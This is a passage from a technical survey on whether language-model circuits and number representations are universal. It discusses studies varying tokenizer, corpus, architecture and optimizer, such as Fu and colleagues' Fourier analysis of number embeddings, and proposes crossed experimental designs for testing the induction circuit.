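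Token numbers matter in these experiments because both copies pass through the same model's weights, and the model has no other sign that two tokens mean the same thing. The numbers are arbitrary between separate models. If a researcher trained one model on the first copy and another on the second, renumbering the tokens would make their training data identical, and the models should differ no more than two trained from different seeds. The experiments therefore do not show that separate models with different vocabularies will form different mechanisms. Gaber and colleagues found that the vectors of the two copies had similar structures, which a linear map could largely align, although matching tokens did not have similar vectors. This is roughly what one would expect from two models trained separately on the same text.

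Both copies are also cut at the same places, so they don't vary the feature of tokenizers that mattered most in the "Dursley" example. A name that takes three tokens in one copy also takes three in the other. These experiments test the effect of giving tokens different identities, while TokSuite and TokEval mainly vary where the text is cut. Neither study of copied English looked for circuits, so it is unclear whether a model trained on two copies forms one induction circuit for both or a separate one for each. Howe and Wingate could test this by giving the model a random sequence in one copy's tokens and then repeating it in the other's.

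### Noise in words and noise in characters

Tokenizers can also make similar models look different. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how models respond as more and more of their input is corrupted. They removed random words or replaced random characters, and fitted each model's remaining performance with

performance = Ae<sup>−kε</sup> + (1 − A),

where ε is the share of words or characters affected and k is the rate of decline. They call a response universal if all the models have the same k. Like the training phases that Michaelov and colleagues found, this concerns behaviour and not mechanisms.

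Nine models that turn sentences into vectors had almost the same rate when words were missing, between 1.41 and 1.57. When characters were wrong, their rates ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. The spread between the curves (their standard deviation as a share of their mean) was 2.2% for missing words and 14.2% for wrong characters. Tao and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities of 18 language models from nine families before and after corruption. The spread was 2.0% for words and 4.8% for characters.

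The paper attributes the common response to missing words to a common training objective. Eight networks with different designs and earlier training had rates from 2.1 to 9.7. After the same further training, which rewards similar vectors for related sentences, their rates were between 1.41 and 1.57. All eight also trained on the same 50,000 sentence pairs, so this experiment alone can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. The objective is still the better explanation, because the nine released models came from several developers and had the same rates.

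The same training brought the responses to wrong characters closer together but still left a wide spread of 13.0%. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizers. Removing a word mostly leaves the other tokens unchanged, while changing one letter can break a word into several unrelated pieces, which differ between tokenizers. At a corruption rate of 10%, one wrong character changed about three tokens, while a missing word changed between 1 and 1.7.

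Other results support this. The spread under character noise fell from 14.2% to 5.6% among models with the MiniLM tokenizer and to 8.6% among those with BERT's, though models that share a tokenizer often share a design and training data too. In a better control, Tao and colleagues kept the same nine models and changed only the noise. When they concentrated the same number of wrong characters in longer runs, the tokens changed less and the spread fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. They also gave CANINE, a network that reads single characters, the same training as three networks with ordinary tokenizers. With 10% of characters wrong, CANINE kept 70% of its performance, while the others kept 49% to 55%.

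The number of altered tokens explains only part of the effect. When a missing word and a wrong character changed the tokens by the same amount, the missing word still moved a model's representation about three times as far. But the study gives a good reason to be careful when interpreting disagreement between model families. Two models may respond differently to text with spelling mistakes or rare names because they received different sequences of tokens, even if they would process the same sequence alike.

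### Looking for known circuits

No study appears to have tested whether a known circuit, such as the one for induction or indirect object identification, forms in models that differ only in their tokenizers. The 14 TokSuite models would be convenient for this test. A researcher could first look for induction heads by running each model on repeated sequences of random tokens from its own vocabulary. Most of the models will probably have these heads, because the test requires only that some token sequence repeats.

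The harder test would use the same sentences for every model, with names that are one token in some vocabularies and several in others. To compare the models fairly, the researcher would score each whole name by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces, then disable the same kinds of attention heads in each model and measure how much the score falls. If the S-inhibition heads mattered in all 14 models, the mechanism would have survived the change of tokenizer, even if the heads acted at a later token when the names were split.

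TokSuite has only one main model for each tokenizer, but Meister's repeated seeds would show how large chance differences are. All the TokSuite models were also trained on the same mixture of text. Researchers could check whether a tokenizer's effect on a circuit depends on the corpus by using the TokEval tokenizers that have one model trained on natural language and another on mathematics and code.

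## Number embeddings, tested by changing one factor at a time

Most experiments that train new models change only one or two of the factors that released models share. Fu and colleagues changed the data, the architecture, the optimizer and the tokenizer in turn, but studied only the embeddings, or token vectors, for the whole numbers from 0 to 999. They wanted to know why number embeddings have the same periodic structure in many models.

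### The same spikes everywhere

To find periodic patterns, they put the embeddings x<sub>0</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>, … x<sub>999</sub> in numerical order and applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the list repeats at each frequency ν:

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ x<sub>n</sub> e<sup>−2πiνn</sup>.

Here N is 1,000, and the sum runs over all the numbers. A pattern that repeats every T numbers makes ‖F(1/T)‖² large, which appears as a spike on a graph. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), an earlier paper by four of the same five researchers, reported spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers.

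Fu and colleagues found these spikes in every system they examined: five transformers (including GPT-2, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3), four language models of other designs (including Mamba and xLSTM), and the word vectors GloVe and FastText, which are much simpler than language models. They then replaced each number's embedding with a single value, the number's frequency in the training corpus. The resulting list of frequencies had the same spikes, although no network had produced it.

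The frequencies are probably periodic because people favour round numbers, so 250 occurs more often than 249 or 251. Training adjusts the vectors of common tokens more often than those of rare ones. A model can therefore pick up the periodic pattern without learning anything about what the numbers mean. The agreement among the spectra of these eleven systems is not enough to show universality, because the corpus alone can account for it.

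### Why a spike is not enough

If a model's number embeddings are useful for arithmetic, later layers should be able to read something from them, such as a number's last digit. Fu and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a logistic regression that learns to predict the remainder of n after division by T. When T is 10, the remainder is the last digit. They scored the probe by Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

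κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

κ is 0% for a probe that guesses at random and 100% for a perfect one. If a probe gets 86.9% of last digits right, its κ is (0.869 − 0.1)/0.9, or 85.4%.

They also proved that a spike doesn't guarantee a good score. Suppose the numbers are grouped by their remainder after division by T, and Φ<sub>T</sub> is the sum of ‖F(ν)‖² over the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T. Then Φ<sub>T</sub>/N equals the average squared distance between the groups' mean embeddings and the overall mean. If Φ<sub>T</sub> is zero, all the groups have the same mean, and logistic regression can do no better than chance.

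Fu and colleagues state this for linear classifiers in general, which is slightly too strong. The groups 0, 0, 0, 4 and 1, 1, 1, 1 have the same mean, but a cut-off at 0.5 classifies seven of the eight values correctly. No cut-off classifies all eight correctly, so perfect separation does require some power at the relevant frequencies.

A large Φ<sub>T</sub> shows that the groups have different means, but the groups may still overlap. The proof uses embeddings with only one dimension,

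x<sub>n</sub> = A × (n mod T) + B × ⌊n/T⌋,

where ⌊n/T⌋ is n/T rounded down. For odd and even numbers, T is 2. With A = 1, the first six embeddings are:

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| B = 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |

In the first row, a cut-off at 0.75 separates all the even numbers below 1,000 from all the odd ones. In the second row, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and no cut-off gets more than 501 of the 1,000 right. The odd numbers' mean is exactly 1 higher than the even numbers' mean in both rows, so the spike is equally strong in both (Φ<sub>2</sub> is 250), even though a probe with a single cut-off can use it only in the first.

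Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a probe can ignore unrelated variation unless it lies in the same directions as the remainder. To measure this overlap, Fu and colleagues find the direction with the highest ratio of variance between groups to variance within them. They trained an LSTM and a transformer on the same text. The LSTM had more Fourier power at period 10, but its highest ratio was about a hundred times smaller, and its probe scored no better than chance. They conclude that several earlier studies, including their own from 2024, were wrong to infer modular structure from Fourier spikes.

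Fu and colleagues call the common spikes "spectral convergence" and the separable remainders "geometric convergence". "Inheritance" is a better term for spectral convergence, because the token counts already contain the spikes.

### Editing the corpus

The controlled experiments used new models with about 300 million parameters. Fu and colleagues trained them on about 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, using Llama 3's tokenizer. To study the effect of the data, they always used a transformer and an optimizer called Muon, and changed only what the model could learn from the text:

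| Change | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0% |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| One number visible at a time | 45.0% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from elsewhere in the corpus | 28.8% |
| Every number resampled at random according to its frequency | about 0% |

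The spikes were almost the same in every row. The last row is the most informative because resampling preserves how often each number occurs but destroys every other pattern involving numbers. Number frequencies are therefore enough to produce the spikes, but not to make the last digit readable.

Separability depends on which tokens occur together, as does the circle of months that Karkada and colleagues derived. Swapping numbers keeps realistic sequences of numbers but breaks their connection with the surrounding words, and κ falls to 28.8%. Showing the model one number at a time keeps that connection but removes the sequences, and κ falls to 45.0%. Either source of information alone supports some separability, but κ stays well below its original score.

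The changes overlap, so the table can't show exactly how much each source contributes. To isolate numbers, Fu and colleagues prevented attention from crossing a boundary halfway between one number and the next. This also shortened the context, so part of the drop from 85.4% to 45.0% may come from losing ordinary words. Similarly, a context of two tokens leaves little room for a second number.

A linear probe can have a low κ even when the embeddings contain the relevant information, because the information may be arranged in a way the probe can't use. Among the other periods, κ with the original text was 96.1% at period 2, 63.5% at period 5 and 34.9% at period 4, and it was near zero at periods 3, 7 and 9. The score at period 5 is surprisingly low because a number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5. The period-10 probe gets 86.9% of last digits right, so converting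 its answers to remainders would give a κ of at least 83.6% at period 5. The embeddings evidently contain the information, but they don't group numbers ending in 1 with numbers ending in 6 in a way that one linear boundary can capture.

Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of these models on six- and nine-digit addition. The model trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on resampled numbers. They suggest that separability helps with arithmetic. This is plausible, but the second model had also never seen a number in a meaningful context, which could have slowed it down in other ways.

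### Architecture and optimizer

The optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Fu and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW, an older and very widely used optimizer, in a transformer and in Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, which are recurrent like an LSTM. All the models learned from the same text, and κ at period 10 was:

| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
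| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | not tested | near chance |

The optimizer matters about as much as the choice among the first three architectures. It also changes their order, with the transformer scoring highest under Muon and Mamba-2 under AdamW. A study that used only one optimizer would have attributed the whole difference to architecture. The smaller gaps may be due to chance. Fu and colleagues average over three seeds and ten ways of splitting the numbers, but these appear to repeat only the probe, not pretraining.

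Word vectors trained on the same text scored between the LSTM and the other networks (29.3% for word2vec). Much of the LSTM's failure came from its lack of residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. When Fu and colleagues added these connections, κ rose from chance to 85% at period 2 and 39% at period 10, even though the LSTM still had no attention or other modern way of handling long contexts.

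Transformers, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 process sequences in very different ways, but all three have residual connections, and the LSTM result indicates that these help to produce the agreement between them. This weakens their agreement as evidence that a feature is universal across architectures. The LSTM was also smaller, with 101 million parameters outside its embeddings compared with the transformer's 189 million. Fu and colleagues argue that capacity doesn't explain the result, because a shallower LSTM did no worse. A larger LSTM would have been a better test, although the improvement from residual connections supports their view.

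In their language experiments, Fu and colleagues tested every combination of three architectures and two optimizers, but otherwise mostly changed one factor at a time. They edited the data only for the transformer trained with Muon, so Mamba-2 might lose more or less than the transformer when the numbers are swapped. All the language experiments used the same tokenizer and either FineWeb-Edu or an edited version of it. Code or financial reports might provide quite different clues about numbers.

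The scores of released models suggest another reason for caution. Fu and colleagues ran the same probe on eight of them, five of which appear here:

| Model | κ at period 3 | κ at period 7 | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | −3.5% | −9.4% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.3% | −7.1% | 99.8% |
| Mamba 2.8B | 99.4% | 5.7% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | −10.2% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671B | 98.8% | 84.4% | 99.9% |

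GPT-2 scores 99.9% at period 10, compared with 85.4% for the new transformer, which is more than twice its size. The new models may need more training. In the new transformer, separability increased smoothly during training. Some of the differences between architectures and optimizers may therefore be differences in learning speed that would disappear as training continued, much as changes to the corpus affected when induction heads formed in Pythia.

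Period 3 may be more useful for testing universality, because a preference for multiples of 5 and 10 can't explain its scores and some models lack the structure. Mamba 2.8B and Llama 3 8B both have it, although they differ in architecture, tokenizer, and probably much of their training text. Fu and colleagues observe that these periods become readable in larger or newer models, but they don't identify the cause.

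### Learning to add

Language isn't the only source of separable remainders. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from random weights on nothing but addition problems, where the tokenizer proved decisive. If it splits long numbers into groups of three digits, 417,382 + 250,905 becomes two smaller sums:

1. The last groups give 382 + 905 = 1,287. The model has to output 287 and carry 1.
2. The first groups give 417 + 250 + 1 = 668.

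In general, each group of the answer is

c<sub>i</sub> = (a<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>i</sub>) mod 1000,

where a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are the corresponding groups of the two numbers and γ<sub>i</sub> is the carry, 0 or 1. The model must treat 287 and 1,287 as the same answer, and a representation that repeats with a period dividing 1,000 does so automatically. Periods 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000. These models also use the same vectors to read tokens and to score possible answers, so the task acts directly on the embeddings.

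If both numbers and their sum are below 1,000, every number is one token and the sum doesn't wrap around. The model could learn to get the right answers by adding modulo 1000, modulo 1111 or in some other way, and all of these would fit the training data equally well.

The results fit this explanation. With numbers of up to nine digits, κ was nearly perfect at periods 2, 5 and 10 with both optimizers. With numbers of up to three digits, κ stayed near zero, and the spikes' positions depended on the optimizer and the seed. With AdamW, the model eventually learned to solve new problems for only one of the two seeds.

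These two tasks differ in more than tokenization. There are only about 500,000 three-digit problems, so the model saw each one about 1,000 times. Fu and colleagues therefore ran a closer comparison on six-digit addition, using one tokenizer that splits numbers into groups of three digits and another that gives most numbers a single token. Only the model with three-digit groups developed the spikes and separable remainders. This is good evidence that tokenization matters, although the second tokenizer's vocabulary needs far more number tokens, so the model sees each one less often.

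Fu and colleagues then changed the number base. In base 10, six-digit addition again produced perfect scores at periods 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, the perfect scores were at periods 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes appeared at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance.

They explain this by the Chinese remainder theorem. Since 10 = 2 × 5 and the factors have no common divisor greater than 1, a number's remainders after division by 2 and by 5 determine its last digit. For example, an odd number that leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 5 must end in 3. A model can therefore split addition modulo 10 into two smaller problems. The same is true of 15 = 3 × 5, but 16 is a power of 2 and can't be split this way.

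This explanation is attractive, but it doesn't fit easily with the earlier one. Multi-token addition in base 16 also requires the model to wrap round, so the model should favour periods that divide the base, such as 2 and 4. No such periods appeared, so wrapping round is evidently not enough by itself. Testing base 12, which splits into 3 × 4, and base 9, which is a power of 3, would show whether the base's factors are responsible.

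Comparisons of released models seldom vary the number system. Almost all corpora, whether English or Chinese, write numbers in base 10, which can make two models' number embeddings alike even when the models learn from entirely separate documents.

### A claim of near-perfect universality

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) describe periodic number representations as "almost perfectly universal". They compared the embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that the same 63 frequencies were the strongest in all of them. The result is less striking because they chose 63 as the largest number that gave perfect agreement. The experiments with resampled numbers weaken it further, since token frequencies alone can produce agreement on the main periods.

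As a control, Štefánik and colleagues tested random word pieces that occur in all the vocabularies, which agreed less across models than numbers did. This shows that numbers are unusual, but not that the models learned how numbers work. Word pieces have no natural order in which a periodic pattern could appear. A better control would be the raw frequencies of the numbers, or the embeddings of a model trained on resampled numbers.

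Other parts of their evidence concern function and don't have this weakness. Their probes recovered the values of numbers left out of probe training with more than 90% accuracy in most of the layers and models tested. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, changing its activations to fit the periodic pattern more closely corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors. These results make a much stronger case that the three families use similar representations.

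But the families' methods of tokenizing numbers are not independent. The vocabularies of Llama 3 and OLMo 2 are both built on that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OLMo 2 also uses those models' rules for splitting text, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Phi 4 also has a token for every number from 0 to 999.

Models that split numbers into single digits, such as Qwen and, according to Altıntaş and colleagues, Aya, have no single embedding for 417. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) gives the example of "1000", which is one token for GPT-2, two for GPT-4 and four for Llama. Comparisons of embeddings for the numbers from 0 to 999 are therefore limited to models with similar tokenizers.

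The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 may also be an exception within one of the three families. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found that its embeddings hardly resemble the usual periodic pattern. It still made mistakes on only 0.05% of addition problems with numbers below 500, fewer than any of the smaller OLMo 2 models. The later study didn't include this model because hardware limits ruled out those above 30 billion parameters.

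The OLMo 2 models share a tokenizer, so the tokenizer alone can't produce the full pattern. However, Kadlčík and colleagues tested for a more regular structure than a few spikes, so the model may still have the spikes that Fu and colleagues found elsewhere. Its accuracy shows that a model can add small numbers well without arranging its embeddings in the usual way.

An embedding is only the input to a circuit. Separable remainders make the last digit easy to decode, but later layers may not use it, or two models may use the same embeddings in different circuits. Researchers could test this in Fu and colleagues' released models by removing the directions that separate last digits and measuring how much addition accuracy drops. They would first have to fine-tune the models trained on language, which are too small to do much arithmetic without fine-tuning.

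## Designs that vary corpus and architecture independently

Separating the effects of corpus, tokenizer and architecture requires a crossed design, in which researchers train a model for every combination of the three. Existing studies cover parts of this design. Fu and colleagues crossed three architectures with two optimizers, and Meister trained models with about twenty tokenizers on two mixtures of text. Michaelov and colleagues came closest to crossing corpus with architecture in their study of training phases, but they studied predictions rather than circuits and left out several combinations.

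### The Parc models

Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 models, called Parc (for "parallel architecture"). Six have Pythia's transformer design, six are Mamba models and six are RWKV-4 models. All have between 130 and 169 million parameters, use Pythia's tokenizer and were trained on about 2 billion tokens of OpenWebText. The seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the text, so three models with the same seed process the same sequences at the same training steps and differ mainly in architecture.

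The analysis also covers Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, which learned from the Pile, and eight GPT-2 models that another project had trained on OpenWebText. As test material, Michaelov and colleagues took about 158,000 words in context from FineWeb, leaving out sentences that occur in either training corpus. They then approximated the probability p that a model gives to a word by

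log p ≈ β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> log p<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub> log p<sub>5</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>s.

Here p<sub>1</sub> is the word's overall frequency, p<sub>5</sub> is its probability after the preceding four words (estimated from counts of five-word sequences), and s measures how close the word is in meaning to its context.

This formula fit best early in training, when word frequency had its strongest effect, and explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in log p at that point, depending on the model. The fit then worsened, but the formula still explained at least half of the variance. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of the Parc models correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures.

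The three architectures therefore make very similar predictions after learning from the same text. This doesn't require a common mechanism, because any competent model gives common words higher probabilities than rare ones. The analysis also has gaps:

| Design | OpenWebText | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia's transformer | 6 seeds | up to 10 seeds per size |
| GPT-2's transformer | 4 seeds at each of 2 sizes | none |
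| Mamba | 6 seeds | none |
| RWKV-4 | 6 seeds | none |

Only the Pythia architecture was trained on both corpora, so the analysis can't show whether Mamba or RWKV would go through the same phases on other text. The two versions of Pythia also differ in more than their corpus, since the original models were trained on four times as many tokens per step, in sequences twice as long.

The two corpora are also too similar for a strong test. Michaelov and colleagues repeated the regression with word counts from the corpus each model was not trained on, and the results hardly changed. The Pile and OpenWebText evidently have much the same statistics for these words. The tokenizers provide even less variation, because every test word is a single token in all the models.

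Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction may be the decisive cause of the phases. They may be right, but all their models perform this task on English text, so neither the task nor the language varies. The factors may also interact, since larger models generally entered the phases earlier in the Pythia suite but later in the GPT-2 suite. The two suites differ in corpus, tokenizer and design, and any of these could be responsible.

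Researchers could search the Parc models for circuits, but these models were trained on about as many tokens as Pythia had processed when its previous-token heads appeared. If a Parc model lacked an induction circuit, that might only be because its training was too short.

### Forty models for one circuit

A full design for the induction circuit might combine two corpora (modern web pages and books published before 1931), two tokenizers (with 8,000 and 100,000 tokens), two architectures (a transformer and Mamba) and five seeds. Covering every combination would require 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 40 models. No published study appears to have done this for any circuit, but it would take relatively little compute. Training a model takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If each model had 160 million parameters and were trained on 10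 billion tokens, all 40 would need about 3.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, less than the 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> needed for one of the largest models in *DataDecide*.

The researchers should fit the tokenizers to a third corpus. If they fitted one tokenizer to the web pages and another to the books, corpus and tokenizer would change together, so they could not separate the effects. If they fitted both tokenizers to the web pages, old-fashioned words would split into more pieces than modern ones, and the book models would have many tokens that never occur in their training text, which is how glitch tokens arise. The resulting problems would look like effects of the corpus. The third corpus could be half web pages and half old books, drawn from documents in neither training corpus. The researchers could then check that each tokenizer splits both training corpora into tokens of about the same average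 length.

They also need a measure that works for both architectures. Suppose that a prompt of random words contains two pairs and then repeats the first word of one pair: "A B … C D … A". A model that copies will answer B. The first step of the induction circuit stores, at B, the information that A came just before, and at D, the information that C came just before. The test exchanges these two records:

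1. Select prompts on which the model answers B.
2. Swap the records, so that D carries the information that A came before it. In the transformer, the records are the outputs of the previous-token heads at B and D. In Mamba, they are the contributions of A and C to the convolution that joins neighbouring tokens.
3. Count how often the model now answers D.
4. Repeat the swap with randomly chosen heads or layers, and subtract the result.

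The score is near 0% if the model doesn't use these records and near 100% if it always does. When a word takes several tokens, the researchers swap the records at its first token and count an answer only if the model completes the whole word. The words in a prompt should share no tokens. The researchers should find components with one set of prompts and score them with another, to avoid choosing components that worked by luck.

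This test matches circuits by function rather than position. Matching by position would be impossible here because Mamba has no attention heads. It is unreliable even among transformers, since the layer of previous-token heads varies between seeds. Trott compares the problem to one in neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells by properties such as function, gene expression and connections because biological networks vary so much. The test needs a causal step because Xu found that the heads with the clearest attention pattern are not always the ones a model relies on.

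### Reading the results

The following scores are invented. Each is the average of five seeds.

| Corpus | Tokenizer | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 100,000 tokens | 84% | 80% |
| Web pages | 8,000 tokens | 80% | 76% |
| Old books | 100,000 tokens | 76% | 52% |
| Old books | 8,000 tokens | 72% | 48% |

The main effect of a factor is the difference between the average scores at its two values:

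- Corpus: (84 + 80 + 80 + 76)/4 − (76 + 52 + 72 + 48)/4 = 80 − 62 = 18 points.
- Tokenizer: 73 − 69 = 4 points.
- Architecture: 78 − 64 = 14 points.

The effect of the corpus also depends on the architecture, which is called an interaction. When old books replace web pages, the transformer's average falls 8 points, from 82% to 74%, while Mamba's falls 28 points, from 78% to 50%. The interaction is the difference between these losses, 20 points. It is more informative than the main effect of 18 points, which describes neither architecture well.

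An experiment that changed one factor at a time would have missed this interaction. Starting from the transformer with web pages and the larger tokenizer (84%), it would have shown a loss of 8 points for the corpus, 4 for the tokenizer and 4 for the architecture. Subtracting these losses from 84% predicts 68% for a model that differs in all three factors, but the table gives 48%. Comparing two released models from opposite corners of the table would have shown a gap of 36 points, with no way to divide it among the factors.

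The crossed design also uses its models efficiently, because all 40 contribute to every main effect. If scores in the same cell have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error of a main effect is

6 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 1.9 points,

and that of the interaction is about 3.8. Changing one factor at a time would take 80 models to match this precision for the main effects, with 20 for the baseline and 20 for each change.

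Different patterns would support different conclusions:

| Pattern in the eight averages | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| All high and close together | convergence across these corpora, tokenizers and architectures |
| High for only one corpus, in every combination | corpus dependence |
| High for only one tokenizer, in every combination | tokenizer dependence |
| High for only one architecture, in every combination | architecture dependence |

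The invented scores don't exactly match any of these rows. The circuit barely depends on the tokenizer, and it depends on the corpus mainly in Mamba. To claim convergence, the researchers would have to decide beforehand how small a difference counts as negligible. If they set the limit at 10 points, the tokenizer effect is negligible, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 8. A large, noisy difference would not count as negligible just because it failed to reach statistical significance.

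If Mamba trained on old books has a low swap score, such as 48%, but copies accurately, it probably has another way of copying. If it also copies badly, it may need more training, since changes to the training text often affect when a mechanism forms rather than whether it forms. The researchers should therefore report copying accuracy alongside the swap score and test several checkpoints.

The standard errors apply only to these two corpora. For a claim about corpora in general, the effective sample size stays close to two however many seeds are added. The same 40 models could instead cover ten corpora with one seed per combination, which would be better if earlier work had already shown that seeds make little difference.

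### Material that already exists

Some of the necessary models and corpora are already public. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the best source on variation between seeds. It includes ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, all with the same corpus, tokenizer and design. The seed changes both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches, so these runs can't separate the two effects. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in their loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. A study with only one seed for each combination of corpus and architecture could mistake such a run for an effect of the corpus.

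*DataDecide* keeps the architecture fixed and changes the corpus. Several of its 25 corpora are versions of Dolma with one component removed, such as program code or Reddit posts. Researchers could test whether a circuit depends on code by comparing models trained with and without it. Three other corpora mix Dolma with DCLM in different proportions, so researchers could also test whether a circuit changes gradually as the mix changes. Each combination of corpus and model size is trained with three seeds, but below the largest size two of the three runs stop early.

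Openly licensed corpora such as the Common Pile, a large collection of public-domain and freely licensed text, leave out most of the web but can still contain documents that other models were trained on. The Common Pile and the Pile, for example, both include research papers from arXiv and questions from Stack Exchange. For a controlled comparison, researchers would also have to keep the architecture and tokenizer fixed by reusing those of an existing model.

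Models trained only on code differ more in their training text, but comparing StarCoder with Pythia also changes the tokenizer and model design. Meister's pairs of models are better controlled because only the training text differs within each pair. Code and web corpora still overlap, since code contains English comments and most web corpora contain some code.

### Models trained on historical text

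Old books and newspapers contain no program code or web boilerplate, apart from what digitisation adds. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and a "modern twin" trained on FineWeb with the same architecture and amount of computation. According to its model card, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, the twin was also trained on 260 billion tokens and is meant for controlled comparisons. The pair is useful for testing the effect of a corpus at a realistic size, provided researchers confirm that both models use the same tokenizer.

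Levine and colleagues ask how much of what researchers know about language models concerns human language in general and how much concerns the web. They gave models Python functions as examples and asked them to write new ones. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes text by shifting each letter five places. A model trained on the old text wrote the decoding function correctly by repeating the encoding step with the plus sign changed to a minus sign. Copying from a prompt evidently doesn't require training on web pages full of code. But this result is about behaviour, and the model may not be using the induction circuit.

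Scanning errors complicate such comparisons. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The errors could affect induction because a name misread once no longer repeats exactly. A weaker induction circuit in a historical model might therefore result from the scanning rather than the age of the text. Researchers could test this by adding similar errors to the modern corpus.

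Some modern information also leaked into the old text, and the talkie model learned about the United Nations from it. A few leaked documents probably matter less for studies of circuits than for studies of forecasting. The conversational version is less suitable because its developers trained it with feedback and dialogues from Anthropic's Claude models, so circuit comparisons should use the base models.

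In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, which follows the Llama 3 architecture, on text from 1700 to 1913. They also fitted a new tokenizer to this corpus to keep out modern vocabulary, so a comparison with Llama 3 changes both corpus and tokenizer. The new tokenizer still uses OpenAI's rules for dividing text before it builds tokens, and these rules limit a number token to three digits. If TypewriterLM and Llama 3 represented numbers in the same periodic way, a shared rule for splitting numbers could still be the reason.

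Historical models aren't necessarily independent of one another either. About 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from Institutional Books, a collection of digitised books from Harvard Library produced by the Institutional Data Initiative. Levine and colleagues also drew on the Initiative's work, so their model and TypewriterLM probably learned from many of the same books.

Using other languages can make the corpora differ more. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918 and models trained on it from scratch, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model whose text ends in 1840. Isolating the effect of the corpus would require modern counterparts to both with the same design. Sets of models with successive cutoff dates are less useful for this purpose because each later corpus contains most of the text in the earlier ones. *Wieszcz-XIX*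 mentions one such series of twelve English models, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022.

On a smaller scale, *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compares models trained on the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with models trained on the BabyLM corpus, which includes speech to children, dialogue and simple Wikipedia articles. It matches the corpora at 10 million or 37 million words. Dialogue and encyclopedia articles probably differ greatly in how they repeat words, which makes the pair useful for studying induction. But Pythia's previous-token heads appear after 2 billion tokens, so models trained on 37 million words might need many passes through the text to form an induction circuit at all.

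### Choosing released models

Researchers who can't train new models can still choose released ones so that the same factors don't always occur together. Before looking for the circuit, they should list each candidate's corpus, tokenizer, design and any model from which it took weights or training text. If a developer hasn't disclosed one of these, it is safer to treat it as shared. The researchers can then drop near-duplicates and look for models that share one factor but differ in another. For a study of copying in small models, a panel might look like this:

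| Model | Corpus | Tokenizer | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | the Pile | GPT-NeoX-20B's | transformer |
| Mamba 130M | the Pile | GPT-NeoX-20B's | Mamba |
| Parc-Pythia 160M | OpenWebText | GPT-NeoX-20B's | transformer |
| Parc-Mamba 130M | OpenWebText | GPT-NeoX-20B's | Mamba |
| Open GPT-2 117M | OpenWebText | GPT-2's | transformer |
| Distilled CPM | Chinese text | its own | transformer |

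The six models in this panel form 15 pairs, of which 4 share a corpus, 6 share a tokenizer and 7 share a broad design. If the panel were six sizes of Pythia, every pair would share all three. The first four models in the table cross two corpora with two architectures, and CPM adds text and a tokenizer that are almost unrelated to those of the other models.

The panel still has weaknesses. OpenWebText overlaps with the Pile, the Parc models had much less training than the others, and the transformers differ in details such as how they represent word order.

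With a larger panel, researchers could estimate the separate contributions of the shared factors. If S<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity between the circuits of models i and j, they could fit

S<sub>ij</sub> = m + aC<sub>ij</sub> + bT<sub>ij</sub> + cD<sub>ij</sub>,

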